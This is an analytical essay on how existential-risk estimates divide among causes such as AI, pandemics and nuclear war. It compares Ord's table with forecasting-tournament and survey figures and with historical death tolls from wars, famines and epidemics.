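*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates AI risk separately for cases where people lose control of the AI and cases where they keep it. It assumes that by 2070 people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable cognitive work as well as a human professional. On that assumption, it estimates a 5.7% chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control and a 6.0% chance of one through AI that people still control, including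 AI-assisted pandemics, nuclear war and lasting tyranny. If Ord's AI row were split in the same proportions, it would become two threats with 26% and 27% of the total, and the effective number would be 4.7.

The near-even split rests on single-number guesses for 16 scenarios. The contest entry sorts AI catastrophes into these scenarios by how intense competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one system dominates and whether AI does what its operators want. Gradual loss of influence appears on both sides of the split, as runaway automated production under loss of control and as the erosion of human values by competition under the other heading.

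If Ord's 1 in 10 covers only loss of control, these proportions would have the opposite effect. The other AI catastrophes would add about 10.5 percentage points to his table, and AI as a whole would make up 70% of the larger total.

### Four rules for dividing causes

Shares of existential risk can add up to 100% only if each possible catastrophe belongs to exactly one category. If a state at war used an AI system to design a pathogen and released it, killing nearly everyone, the event could count as an AI catastrophe, an engineered pandemic or a war.

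If threats are classified by physical mechanism, a catastrophe in which AI helps create a deadly disease is a pandemic, because the disease kills the victims. Ord follows something like this rule in his 2024 update, where his discussion of pandemics includes language models that help people make bioweapons. But the rule would split his AI category, since a system that seized power might use a pathogen. It would also put natural and engineered pandemics together, although he rates engineered ones as far riskier. And it has no obvious place for a permanent tyranny that leaves people alive.

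If we classify threats **by the actor responsible**, the catastrophe belongs to the state that released the pathogen, or perhaps partly to the company that built the AI. FJehn (2026), in *Who shapes global risk?*, argues that most human-made hazards come from small networks of powerful actors. Individuals who want to kill everyone generally lack the means. FJehn cites Sandberg and Nelson's model of biological attacks, in which weak attackers are more numerous but powerful ones are more likely to complete every step. The United States and Russia hold almost 90% of nuclear weapons, and only a few companies build the most powerful AI models.

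Grouping threats by actor can reveal concentration that a list of technologies doesn't show. FJehn suggests that the United States military could be the largest single contributor to global risk, because of its nuclear arsenal, carbon emissions and work on autonomous weapons. But a country's share of the world's warheads doesn't measure its share of the probability of catastrophe, since a war could start between two countries with small arsenals. And no actor causes a supervolcanic eruption, although governments can be to blame for failing to prepare.

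**Classifying by what would prevent it** puts the case in at least three places. Restrictions on the AI system, a peace agreement or better defences against disease might each have stopped it. The contest entry recommends stronger rules on using AI in research that could also produce weapons. A commenter replied that the defences against an AI-designed pandemic would look much like those against any other, such as early detection, quarantine and rapid vaccine production, and the two can both be right. This rule is probably the most useful one for a funder, but if every measure that would have worked gets full credit, the shares add up to more than 100%.

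A rule based on **statistical independence** groups causes that tend to rise and fall together. War makes both the weapon and the reckless use of AI more likely, so all three would merge. Taken far enough, the rule would merge nearly all human-made threats, which account for 99.9% of the risk in Ord's table. It can also divide threats too finely. Accidents at two virus laboratories on different continents may be almost independent, so each laboratory would count as a separate threat. Independence is a matter of degree, and the rule sets no threshold for how much correlation justifies a merger.

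Ord's rows don't follow any of these rules consistently. Nuclear war is a type of conflict, unaligned AI is a failure of control, and the row for unforeseen risks covers whatever we don't yet know about. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he separates natural from human-made risks partly for convenience, so that humanity's long survival is evidence about all the natural risks. That is a good reason to separate them, but it doesn't help divide the human-made threats, where nearly all the risk is.

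### Risk factors and the last cause

*Existential risk factor*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, defines a risk factor as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one directly. It defines a security factor as anything that lowers that probability.

Ord's main example is war between great powers. To measure its effect, he imagines pressing a button that removes all chance of such a war over the next century, and asks how far total existential risk would fall. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it would fall by something like a tenth, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. A tenth of his 1 in 6 total is 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. Nuclear war accounts for only 0.1 points in his table. Even if the button removed all of that risk, at least 1.6 points of the risk due to great-power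 war must be in other rows, such as AI and engineered pandemics.

poppinfresh (2022), in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, reaches a similar figure by a different route, putting the chance that great-power war leads to an existential disaster before 2100 at between 1% and 2%. This includes wars that destroy humanity directly and wars that leave it too weak to survive a later disaster. It does not include the effects of international tension without war, which poppinfresh thought too uncertain to model. Tension could make countries cooperate less and rush dangerous weapons, but it could also lead them to develop better defences. So the agreement with Ord is weaker than it looks, since his button would remove some of the weapons-building that poppinfresh leaves out. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives 0.05% to 2% for catastrophes directly due to war in the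 next century, a range wide enough to put war near the bottom of Ord's human-made threats or level with his "other anthropogenic risks".

Classifying each catastrophe by its last cause makes risk factors easy to miss. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* describes a hypothetical pandemic that kills much of humanity, followed by a war that permanently destroys what remains of civilisation. The war would be listed as the only cause, even if people would have recovered from it without the pandemic. EA Forum's *Compound existential risk* gives a real, much smaller example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway that was congested because a terrorist attack had closed another airport. A list of last causes would include the collision but omit the attack.

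Gradual damage creates the same problem. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes AI-driven disruptions that slowly weaken democratic institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. If that shock were a financial crisis, a list that classified catastrophes by their last cause would put the collapse under finance rather than AI.

Statistics alone can't separate threats from factors either, because correlation runs both ways. If war makes a pandemic more likely, a pandemic is also evidence that there has been a war. A commenter on *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* concludes that what counts as a factor depends on the problem someone is working on. A biosecurity specialist sees great-power conflict as an outside factor, while someone trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan might see bioterrorism as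 one.

Ord's button avoids having to choose a last cause, but its results don't add up to the total risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that requires both a war and an engineered pathogen. Removing either one would lower the risk by 1 percentage point, but removing both would also lower it by only 1 point.

Correlation between whole threats can change their ranking by importance in the same way. The table's entries for AI (10%) and engineered pandemics (3.3%) would be the same whether or not the two risks were correlated. If these were the only two threats and they were independent, removing AI would lower the combined risk by 9.7 points and removing pandemics would lower it by 3.0. If pandemics would destroy humanity only in futures where AI would have done so anyway, removing AI would lower the combined risk by 6.7 points and removing pandemics would not lower it at all.

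*Combination existential risks* suggests that nuclear war and a pandemic might be existential together even if neither is alone. Ord is sceptical of double catastrophes, because two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of coinciding. He allows that correlations could raise this, and that a common stress could matter more than a rare coincidence. For example, he suggests that ordinary climate change might strain governments enough to raise the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth. On his figures, that would account for about 1.2 percentage points of risk, 12 times his estimate for climate change as a direct threat. His own rough guess for climate change as a risk factor was 0.1 to 1 percentage point.

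Four critics of Ord's chapter on the risk landscape accept his mathematics for combining risks and welcome the idea of risk factors, but they object that he gives readers several ways to judge a threat's importance and no way to combine them. One person might put AI first because it has the highest probability and might come without warning. Another might put nuclear war first because it could happen sooner and would make other catastrophes more likely. The critics ask how these two could settle their disagreement without each choosing the criterion that favours the answer they already had. Anyone estimating shares of total risk can at least insist on a single measure, but must still choose between last causes and Ord's button.

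### Threats that nobody has named

The row for unforeseen risks covers an unknown number of threats. It might contain one serious danger or fifty minor ones, so its tie with engineered pandemics doesn't mean that some single unforeseen threat is as dangerous as engineered pandemics. On Ord's figures, though, AI has three times the probability of the whole row, so it must also outrank every threat in it.

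Grouping even a few threats together can also obscure a large one. Aird points out that Ord's category "other anthropogenic risks" contains only five items but has a 1 in 50 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The items therefore average about 1 in 250, four times the probability for nuclear war, and at least one must be that high or higher.

Leaving out the unforeseen risks would make Ord's table look more concentrated. AI and engineered pandemics would make up 85% of the remaining total instead of 70%, and the effective number of threats would fall from 2.9 to 2.1. Keeping the unforeseen risks but dividing them into ten equal threats would raise the effective number only to 3.1. So including an allowance for unknown risks changes the result much more than dividing it finely does.

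Unforeseen threats could account for most of the risk. The usual argument for this is that earlier lists would have missed today's leading threats. If experts in 1930 had assigned risks to the century from 2020 and somehow arrived at Ord's totals, their "other" category would have included AI, engineered pandemics and the risks still unforeseen today, which together make up 88% of the total.

This is a good argument against treating any century-long list as complete. It is weaker for the next decade or two, because a new technology usually needs time to become dangerous. Ord would also have to raise his estimate for the pool almost fivefold, from 1 in 30 to nearly 1 in 6, for it to hold more than half of his total. That is outside the factor of three he allowed. At three times his estimate, the pool would tie with AI, each at 39% of the total.

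A commenter on Aird's post, Tobias, thought Ord's figures for unforeseen and engineered threats were already too high. If such threats had a 3% chance of killing everyone, he asked, shouldn't there be many smaller disasters that kill a tenth of humanity? Another commenter replied that some dangers rarely come in smaller versions. An AI able and willing to kill a tenth of humanity could probably kill everyone, and a physics accident that ignited the atmosphere would not stop partway. The commenter added that unknown dangers that did have smaller versions would tend to become known.

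Aird's answer is more persuasive. He expects most unforeseen risk to come from technologies that don't exist yet, so the absence of small disasters is weak evidence about that risk. For unknown dangers that already exist, he thinks the absence should count partly as evidence that they have no small versions and partly as evidence that they are unlikely.

### Which claims survive re-division

Splitting a category doesn't change the combined probability of its parts. On Ord's figures, AI and engineered pandemics account for 70% of the risk no matter how many threats they contain. But the claim that two threats account for 70% depends on how he divides the risks into categories. If AI risk were split into four categories with 40%, 25%, 25% and 10% of it, even the four largest categories overall would account for just under 70% of the total.

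The gap between human-made and natural threats is more secure, because splitting AI risk into smaller categories doesn't move any of it to asteroids. Nuclear war's share as a direct cause also stays small however the other rows are split, but this doesn't mean that preventing great-power war would do little good.

If AI risk is split into several threats, the largest of them still ranks first only if it accounts for more than a third of the AI risk and the other threats stay separate. Even if AI is treated as one threat, its rank relative to engineered pandemics depends on which category includes AI-designed pathogens. If such pathogens made up a third of Ord's estimate for AI, moving them to engineered pandemics would put both threats at 1 in 15.

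## How concentrated today's estimates are

Ord's table is one person's judgement, so its concentration might be peculiar to him. But other people have estimated several threats at once, and by the same measures most of their lists are also concentrated, usually in AI. The lists differ much more in which threat they rank second.

### Two earlier lists

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed specialists at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. Aird's database records their median estimates of the chance that each threat would cause human extinction by 2100. Superintelligent AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single molecules) each got 5%. Wars of all kinds got 4%, the biggest engineered pandemic 2%, nuclear wars 1% and nanotechnology accidents 0.5%. Natural pandemics and nuclear terrorism got less than 0.1% each.

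These eight figures sum to 17.6%. The two largest each make up 28% of that total, and the effective number of threats is 4.3. The categories overlap, since "wars" presumably includes nuclear wars, but dropping nuclear wars as a separate item only lowers the effective number to 3.9. The respondents' median for extinction from all causes was 19%, which *Extinction of the human species* notes is close to Ord's 1 in 6. The two sources therefore give similar totals but divide them differently. Nanotechnology was a joint leader in 2008, while in Ord's table it is one of five items in a category that gets 2% altogether.

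Aird also lists Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 estimates of the chance of a collapse without recovery or the end of all human life within a century. He took them from a later review and had not read the original report. He records AI at 0 to 10%, ecological catastrophe and "uncertain" risks at 0.5% each, and seven other threats at 0.01% or less. The sum is concentrated in a few threats wherever AI falls in its range, but the largest risk depends on the AI figure. If AI is at 5%, it makes up 83% of the sum, and if it is at zero, ecological catastrophe and uncertain risks together make up 98%.

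Agreement between such lists is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Aird warns, many of the estimators had probably seen each other's numbers or talked at length. Even so, the AI estimates in his database range from 0.05% to 50%, partly because they don't all estimate the same outcome.

### The tournament of 2022

A more careful attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, the participants were 32 experts on AI, 48 experts on other existential risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events a year or two away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages in which participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons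 and tried to improve each other's accuracy.

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so the organisers paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted the others' answers. They hoped these skills might be early signs of long-range accuracy.

The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert at 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For single threats, the superforecasters' medians were:

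- 0.38% for AI;
- 0.074% for nuclear war;
- 0.01% for engineered pathogens.

AI accounts for 82% of the sum of these three, and the effective number is 1.4. The median AI expert gave 3.0% for AI, and the median nuclear expert gave 0.55% for nuclear war. These figures are seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters', but the split between the two threats is almost the same. AI's share of their combined risk is 84% on the superforecasters' figures and 85% on the experts'.

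The expert ratio is fragile because it compares two different groups, and only 14 nuclear experts answered. A recalculation from the individual answers put the nuclear experts' median at 3% rather than 0.55%, which would equal the median for AI. Members of the public surveyed in the tournament gave medians of 2% for both AI and nuclear war.

Superforecasters differed from Ord most sharply over which risk ranks second. They rated extinction from nuclear war 7.4 times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens, whereas Ord rates engineered pandemics 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. They were estimating different outcomes, which might explain a little of this disagreement, but hardly a reversal of that size.

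Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, in four months of argument, neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower probabilities for every threat, but a later check of the experts' short-term forecasts found no meaningful link between accuracy and how much long-term risk they saw. The expert sample was also unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, and commenters on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. These findings are a reason not to read "experts" as the settled view of a profession, though they don't show which group is right.

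### Medians need not add up

The superforecasters' three medians sum to 0.46%, less than half their median total of 1%. The other 0.54% isn't an estimate of the risk from threats outside the list, because the medians of the parts need not add up to the median of the total.

Adding up the median estimates for each threat can give a total that is too low or too high. Suppose three people each see a 3% chance of extinction, the first entirely from AI, the second entirely from nuclear war and the third entirely from pathogens. The median for each threat is zero, because two of the three people give it zero, but the median total is 3%. If each person instead gives 3% to two of the threats and zero to the third, and each leaves out a different threat, the median for each threat is 3%. These medians add up to 9%, although each person's total is about 6%.

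This leaves the superforecasters' shares uncertain even if we accept all their answers. AI accounts for 82% of the sum of the three medians but only 38% of the median total. If the missing 0.54% consisted of many tiny threats, the top two threats would make up 45% of the total and the effective number would be nearly 7. If it were a single threat, that threat would be the largest, at 54%. If the gap is only a product of taking medians, 82% may be about right. The experts' 3% for AI is half of their 6% total, but the 3% comes only from the AI experts.

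The only way to avoid the problem is to calculate each respondent's shares first and then summarise them. Where that is not possible, the safest way to compare lists is by the ratios between threats the lists have in common.

### The lists side by side

Mandel also gives estimates from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. In July 2023, users gave a 41% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would be due to AI. They gave 33% to nuclear war, 27% to biotechnology, 5% to climate change or attempts to engineer the climate, and 3% to nanotechnology. These add up to 109%. Different numbers of people answered each question, so nobody had to make the answers consistent. The table divides each figure by this total, as it does for every other list.

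| Estimates | Threats listed | Largest threat | Its share | Top two | Effective number | AI's share of AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | 8 | AI and nanotechnology weapons (tied) | 28% each | 57% | 4.3 | 63% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015, with AI at 5% | 10 | AI | 83% | 91% | 1.4 | over 99% |
| Ord, 2020 | 11 | AI | 53% | 70% | 2.9 | 74% |
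| Superforecasters, 2022 | 3 | AI | 82% | 98% | 1.4 | 82% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 2 | AI | 85% | 100% | 1.4 | – |
| Metaculus, July 2023 | 5 | AI | 38% | 68% | 3.4 | 41% |

AI leads or ties for the lead in every row. The top two of three threats always make up at least two thirds of the total, so the superforecasters' 98% is less striking than it looks beside the Oxford survey's 57%, which covers more threats. The last column avoids this problem by using the same three threats in every row, with Metaculus's biotechnology question standing in for engineered pandemics. Ord's figure in that column falls between those of the Oxford respondents and the superforecasters.

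Metaculus has the most even split, probably in part because its questions are about catastrophes rather than extinction. The tournament shows how much this can matter. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance that some catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would do so, which is about one eleventh of the total. For extinction, the figures are 1% and 0.01%, so the pathogen's share falls to one hundredth.

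### A hundred billion to one

Medians also don't show how much the answers varied. The superforecasters' answers on extinction from AI by 2100 spanned the hundred-billion-fold range noted earlier, even excluding answers of exactly zero. Answers on nuclear war were closer together, mostly around 1 in 1,000, although one person gave 1 in a trillion. Most of the 29 AI experts who answered the AI question gave estimates between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. The 15 people the tournament classed as general experts on existential risk agreed most closely, but their answers still differed by one or two orders of magnitude.

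Estimates of extinction risk from AI vary so widely that AI's share of the total could be almost anything. If the superforecasters' medians for nuclear war and pathogens are held fixed, an estimate of 1 in a million for AI gives it 0.1% of the three-threat total, and nuclear war leads with 88%. An estimate of 10% gives AI 99%. Yet the effective number never rises above 2.3, whatever the estimate for AI. On this short list, the disagreement over AI determines which threat leads but has much less effect on whether the risk is concentrated.

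The method of combining the answers also matters. If 87 of 88 people put the AI risk at 0.38% and one says 50%, the median is still 0.38%, but the average is 0.94%, and AI's share of the three risks rises from 82% to 92%. Very low answers barely affect an average, because 1 in a billion and 1 in a quadrillion both add almost nothing to it. They have more effect on a geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude. Lowering one of 88 answers by eleven orders of magnitude cuts the geometric mean by a quarter, and a single zero makes it zero. Most of the hundred-billion-fold range lies among the low answers, so it affects an ordinary average less than its size suggests.

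People may disagree less about each threat's share of the total risk than about its probability. The Forecasting Research Institute found that answers were highly correlated across threats, so people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and biological risks. Someone who says 10% for AI and 2% for nuclear war has the same shares as someone who says 0.1% and 0.02%. Dividing each person's figures by their total removes the effect of general pessimism, but not disagreement about a particular threat.

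The wording of a question can change estimates nearly as much as these differences between people do. Among members of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when the organisers asked for a percentage, but 1 in 30 million when they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. If the change of wording lowers the estimates for every threat by the same factor, each threat's share of the total risk stays the same. If it mainly lowers the estimates for unfamiliar threats such as AI, then AI's share depends on how the question is asked. An employee of the institute thought that the experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible to this effect, but the tournament had not tested this on them.

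### Grilo's much lower figures

Vasco Grilo, who writes on the EA Forum, thinks Ord's figures are many orders of magnitude too high. He estimates the annual probability of extinction at 5.93 × 10⁻¹² (about 1 in 170 billion) for nuclear war, 3.38 × 10⁻¹⁴ for supervolcanoes and 2.20 × 10⁻¹⁴ for asteroids and comets. Ord's estimate for nuclear war is 1 in 1,000 over a century, which is about 1 in 100,000 a year if spread evenly, or 1.7 million times Grilo's estimate.

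In Grilo's estimates, nuclear war accounts for 99% of the combined risk from these three threats, so the effective number of threats is 1.02. Using Ord's figures for the same three, nuclear war's share would be 91%. Both sets of estimates therefore have nuclear war dominating this group, but they differ by a factor of more than a million on how dangerous it is. Grilo's set leaves out AI and engineered pandemics, which usually lead longer lists, so we can't tell from it whether total risk is concentrated, or where.

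A commenter objected that Grilo's estimate of 1 in 170 billion implies extraordinary confidence in a model, because giving even a little weight to models with higher estimates would raise the figure enormously. Giving 1% of the weight to Ord's estimate, for instance, raises the annual probability of extinction by nuclear war to 1 in 10 million, about 17,000 times Grilo's figure. Grilo replied that he had allowed for uncertainty by assuming a 1 in a million chance of extinction if food production fell short, and that the weight given to a model should depend partly on whether its predictions are plausible. He thinks the history of conflict makes high extinction risk implausible.

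The reply is reasonable in that nobody has to give weight to every proposed model. But 1% is very little weight to give to the possibility that one's model is badly wrong, and it would be enough to determine each threat's share of the risk as well as the total. A mixture of 1% Ord's figures and 99% Grilo's for all three threats has almost exactly Ord's shares. When one set of estimates is a million times higher than another, the higher set determines the mixture unless its weight is close to zero.

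### Where the numbers come from

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, by SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. It rated the methods behind them on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use for small research groups, and usefulness for policy. No method was best on all four criteria. But Beard, Rowe and Fox found that researchers often keep citing poorly made estimates when better ones exist.

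Some of the claims contain no information about particular threats. The doomsday argument, for example, concerns only how long humanity will last, so it can't be used to divide the risk between AI and asteroids. It starts from the premise that we are unlikely to be among the very first humans who will ever live, so the number still to come is probably not vastly greater than the number born so far. Estimates from different versions range from a chance below 2.5% that humanity will die out within the next 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it will do so within the next century. Beard, Rowe and Fox rate the method very low on everything except ease of use.

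For natural hazards, researchers can count past events. *Extinction of the human species* reports that astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, which puts the chance of such an impact in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. The geological record of supervolcanoes is harder to read. One estimate puts the average time between eruptions as large as Toba's, 74,000 years ago, at anywhere from 60,000 to 6 million years. These figures measure how often impacts and eruptions happen, and researchers still have to judge how likely each is to kill everyone.

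Nuclear war and pandemics have partial records. Researchers have estimated their risks by extrapolating from past death tolls or by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that would lead to disaster. Martin Hellman, for example, treated a nuclear war arising from a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis as a sequence of four events. Others estimated the chance that experiments making influenza more dangerous would cause a pandemic by multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that containment then fails. Two groups using this simple model reached estimates more than seven orders of magnitude apart. Breaking a disaster into steps makes the assumptions visible, but they can still be guesses.

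The evidence on engineered pandemics supports very different estimates. According to Aird's database, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie put the annual probability of an existential catastrophe from biological warfare or terrorism at about 0.00019%, or 0.019% over a century. Ord's figure is about 175 times higher. Replacing his figure with theirs would raise AI's share of the summed risks in Ord's table from 53% to 64% and leave unforeseen risks alone in second place.

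AI has the least direct evidence. Beard, Rowe and Fox mention an attempt to extrapolate from past AI failures, but it produced no probability. Estimates of AI risk come from surveys and from arguments about what a highly capable system might do. In Ord's table, the larger shares have less evidence behind them. Asteroids have the best record and one of the smallest shares, while AI and unforeseen risks have no record of comparable events and together account for 70%. The measured concentration therefore depends almost entirely on judgement. The ranking could still be right, because a new danger would have no record even if it were the largest one.

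Beard, Rowe and Fox recommend wider use of structured methods for questioning experts, such as the Delphi technique, in which panelists answer in several rounds and see a summary of the others' views between rounds. The tournament was a serious attempt at something similar, but its participants barely converged, so better procedure alone may not produce a shared ranking.

### After the tournament

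The tournament's AI figures are dated because its forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the time, few of the superforecasters expected artificial general intelligence by 2050. The paper that Karger and colleagues published in 2025 reports those same forecasts.

Opinion moved quickly after the tournament ended. Mandel reports that between November 2022 and July 2023, the Metaculus median for machines matching human intelligence by 2040 rose from 60% to 92%. The forecast chance that AI would be the cause of any global catastrophe had stayed between 20% and 30% for three years, then rose to between 30% and 50%. The corresponding forecast for nuclear war changed much less. If the superforecasters' views moved in the same direction, AI's share of the risk in their forecasts would now be higher than the 82% above.

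Newer surveys aren't direct replacements for the tournament. One published in 2024 asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or something equally bad. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them put the chance at 10% or more. The sample is large, but the survey covers only one threat, so it can't be used to calculate each threat's share of the total risk.

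The World Economic Forum's 2025 survey of more than 1,300 experts ranks threats differently from the table above. For the next ten years, 40% of respondents saw global catastrophic risks looming from environmental causes, 18% from geopolitical ones and 12% from technological ones. Extreme weather was their leading worry, and harm from AI came fifth, mostly because of lost jobs and military misuse. The survey did not ask about extinction. Its ranking is compatible with Ord's, since a threat can be the most likely to do serious damage this decade and among the least likely to end humanity. But it does show that AI's lead in the table is specific to the question of existential risk, which was put mostly to people who already study it.

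In his 2024 update, Ord explains why he thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen. Emissions were no longer following the worst of the standard scenarios, and climate scientists had narrowed the range of warming they thought likely if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. A reader replied that the same scientists now expected serious harm at lower temperatures, which is a reason to think the risk is higher. On nuclear risk, Ord pointed to the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. He had kept his nuclear estimate low partly because he knew of no scientific mechanism by which a war with existing arsenals could cause extinction, and larger arsenals would weaken that reason.

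These clear changes hardly affect concentration. Doubling his figure for nuclear war and halving the one for climate change would move AI's share from 52.7% to 52.5%. Only large changes to his largest estimates could make much difference, and for those risks he described some developments that raise the risk and others that lower it.

On pandemics, he weighed the rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines and better detection of new pathogens against weak spending on defence and the danger that language models would help people make biological weapons. Later that year, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria" because these synthetic organisms, built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

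Ord found some comfort in AI's shift from game-playing agents to language models, which had learned a great deal about human values and did not inherently pursue goals, but he weighed this against the race between the largest technology companies. He expected people to succeed in turning language models into agents, and a commenter pointed out that Anthropic had already enabled its model to operate a computer. Companies have since made such agents a main focus of development, so the more reassuring half of his assessment no longer holds up well.

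## The record of mass-death catastrophes, by cause

Nobody has observed an existential catastrophe, but wars, famines and epidemics have killed large parts of humanity, and we can split those deaths among causes as we did with the estimates of risk. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, did much of the counting for his post *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, forced labour, famines, epidemics and natural disasters, and divided each event's death toll by the world population when it began. He left out genocides because many happened during wars whose death tolls already included the victims.

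His longer list has 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. A stricter list has 17 that killed at least 1% and lasted less than a decade.

| Cause | Killed at least 0.1% | Share | Killed at least 1% within a decade | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 33 | 39% | 4 | 24% |
| Famine | 28 | 33% | 8 | 47% |
| Epidemic | 15 | 18% | 5 | 29% |
| Forced labour | 6 | 7% | 0 | – |
| Natural disaster | 3 | 4% | 0 | – |
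| *Effective number of causes* | 3.4 | | 2.8 | |

Steinhardt lists the 17 events in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of the post. He counts five wars and four epidemics among them, but the list contains four wars and five epidemics, so the table uses the numbers from the list. The effective number is the same either way.

By count, mass death is about as concentrated as Ord's risk estimates. The top two causes account for 72% of the longer list, compared with 70% for the top two threats in Ord's table. But the most common cause changes from war on the longer list to famine on the stricter one.

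### Counting deaths instead of events

A simple count gives the Black Death, which killed about 27% of humanity, the same weight as the First World War, which killed about 1%. Weighting the 17 events by death toll changes the shares greatly, as does the choice of period.

| Events and weighting | Epidemics | Famines | Wars | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17, by count | 29% | 47% | 24% | 2.8 |
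| All 17, by number of deaths | 52% | 22% | 25% | 2.6 |
| All 17, by fraction of humanity killed | 70% | 16% | 14% | 1.9 |
| The 11 since 1500, by count | 27% | 55% | 18% | 2.5 |
| The 11 since 1500, by number of deaths | 25% | 35% | 40% | 2.9 |
| The 11 since 1500, by fraction of humanity killed | 31% | 44% | 25% | 2.8 |

Epidemics, famines and wars each lead at least one row. The fraction of humanity killed is probably the best weighting for a comparison with existential risk, because 10 million deaths were a much larger share of the population in the year 750 than in 1940. By this measure, epidemics account for 70% of the total over the whole period, but only because of two outbreaks of plague. The Black Death killed 122 million people between 1346 and 1353, and the Plague of Justinian killed 39 million, or 15% of humanity, in the 540s. None of the other 15 events killed as much as 5%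 of humanity. Without the two plagues, epidemics would account for 20% of the total, behind both famines and wars.

Which war was the largest depends on the measure. The Second World War killed the most people, 70 million. The Mongol conquests killed a larger fraction of humanity, 9.3%, but over two centuries. Among wars shorter than a decade, the An Lushan Rebellion in eighth-century China killed the largest fraction, 4.6%. Steinhardt's largest entry for famines is the drought and famine in China around the Taiping Rebellion, from 1850 to 1873, with 60 million deaths, or 4.7% of humanity. Among short famines, the one in Europe between 1315 and 1317 killed the largest fraction, 1.7%.

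Deaths are also concentrated within each cause. An earlier table in Steinhardt's draft gives the share of humanity killed in each of the 33 wars on the longer list. These shares add up to 43%, and the five largest wars account for almost two thirds of that. The shares for the two plagues add up to 42%.

### How often catastrophes happen

Eleven of the 17 largest events have happened since 1500, which gives a base rate of about 2% a year. For events that kill at least 10% of humanity, Steinhardt gives a rate of 0.2% a year, or one every five centuries. That implies about a 5% chance of such an event in the next 25 years.

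No event on the stricter list since 1500 comes close to 10%; the largest is the Second World War, at 3.1%. Steinhardt gets the 0.2% from a power law with a tail exponent of 1, which he fitted to the severity of the events. Under this rule, the chance that a short catastrophe kills at least a fraction r of humanity is roughly proportional to 1/r. If 17 events killed at least 1%, the rule predicts eight or nine above 2% and about two above 10%. The list has five above 2% and two above 10%.

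The rule fits tolerably, but the fit depends largely on the two plagues. The usual formula for estimating a tail exponent gives about 1.4 for all 17 events, with a standard error of 0.3, not far from Steinhardt's 1. For the 11 events since 1500, it gives about 2.7, with a standard error of 0.8. That exponent would put the rate of 10% catastrophes at around 1 in 20,000 a year instead of 1 in 500. Steinhardt's 0.2% therefore combines the frequency of catastrophes since 1500 with the severity of two earlier ones. A direct count gives two events above 10% in about 2,000 years, or 0.1% a year, half his figure.

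The rule also fails for smaller events. It predicts a short catastrophe killing at least 0.1% of humanity about once every five years, but the list has slightly less than one a decade. Steinhardt suggests that many smaller events are missing from the sources, or that the true distribution is lognormal. Even a perfect fit up to the Black Death's 27% would not show that the rule holds up to 100%.

### Missing events and uncertain tolls

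The longer list has 29 events from the first fifteen centuries AD and 51 from the five centuries since. Steinhardt thinks the difference is mostly due to missing records. The number of events jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s for every cause, including famine, which better farming should have made rarer. Records may also be missing more often for some causes than for others. If chroniclers recorded wars more reliably than famines, for example, war's share of the longer list is too high.

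Death tolls are uncertain even for recent events. Steinhardt's draft gives 91 million deaths for the Second World War in one table and 70 million in another. Such differences can decide whether an event is included. He puts the Great Chinese Famine of 1959–1961 at 29 million deaths, just under 1% of the world population, but a toll of 30 million would put it on the stricter list.

Epidemics lead the other causes over the whole period regardless of the exact toll of the Black Death. They account for 68% of the total fraction killed if the Black Death killed 100 million people, and 76% if it killed 200 million. If we left out the Plague of Justinian, they would still account for 61%.

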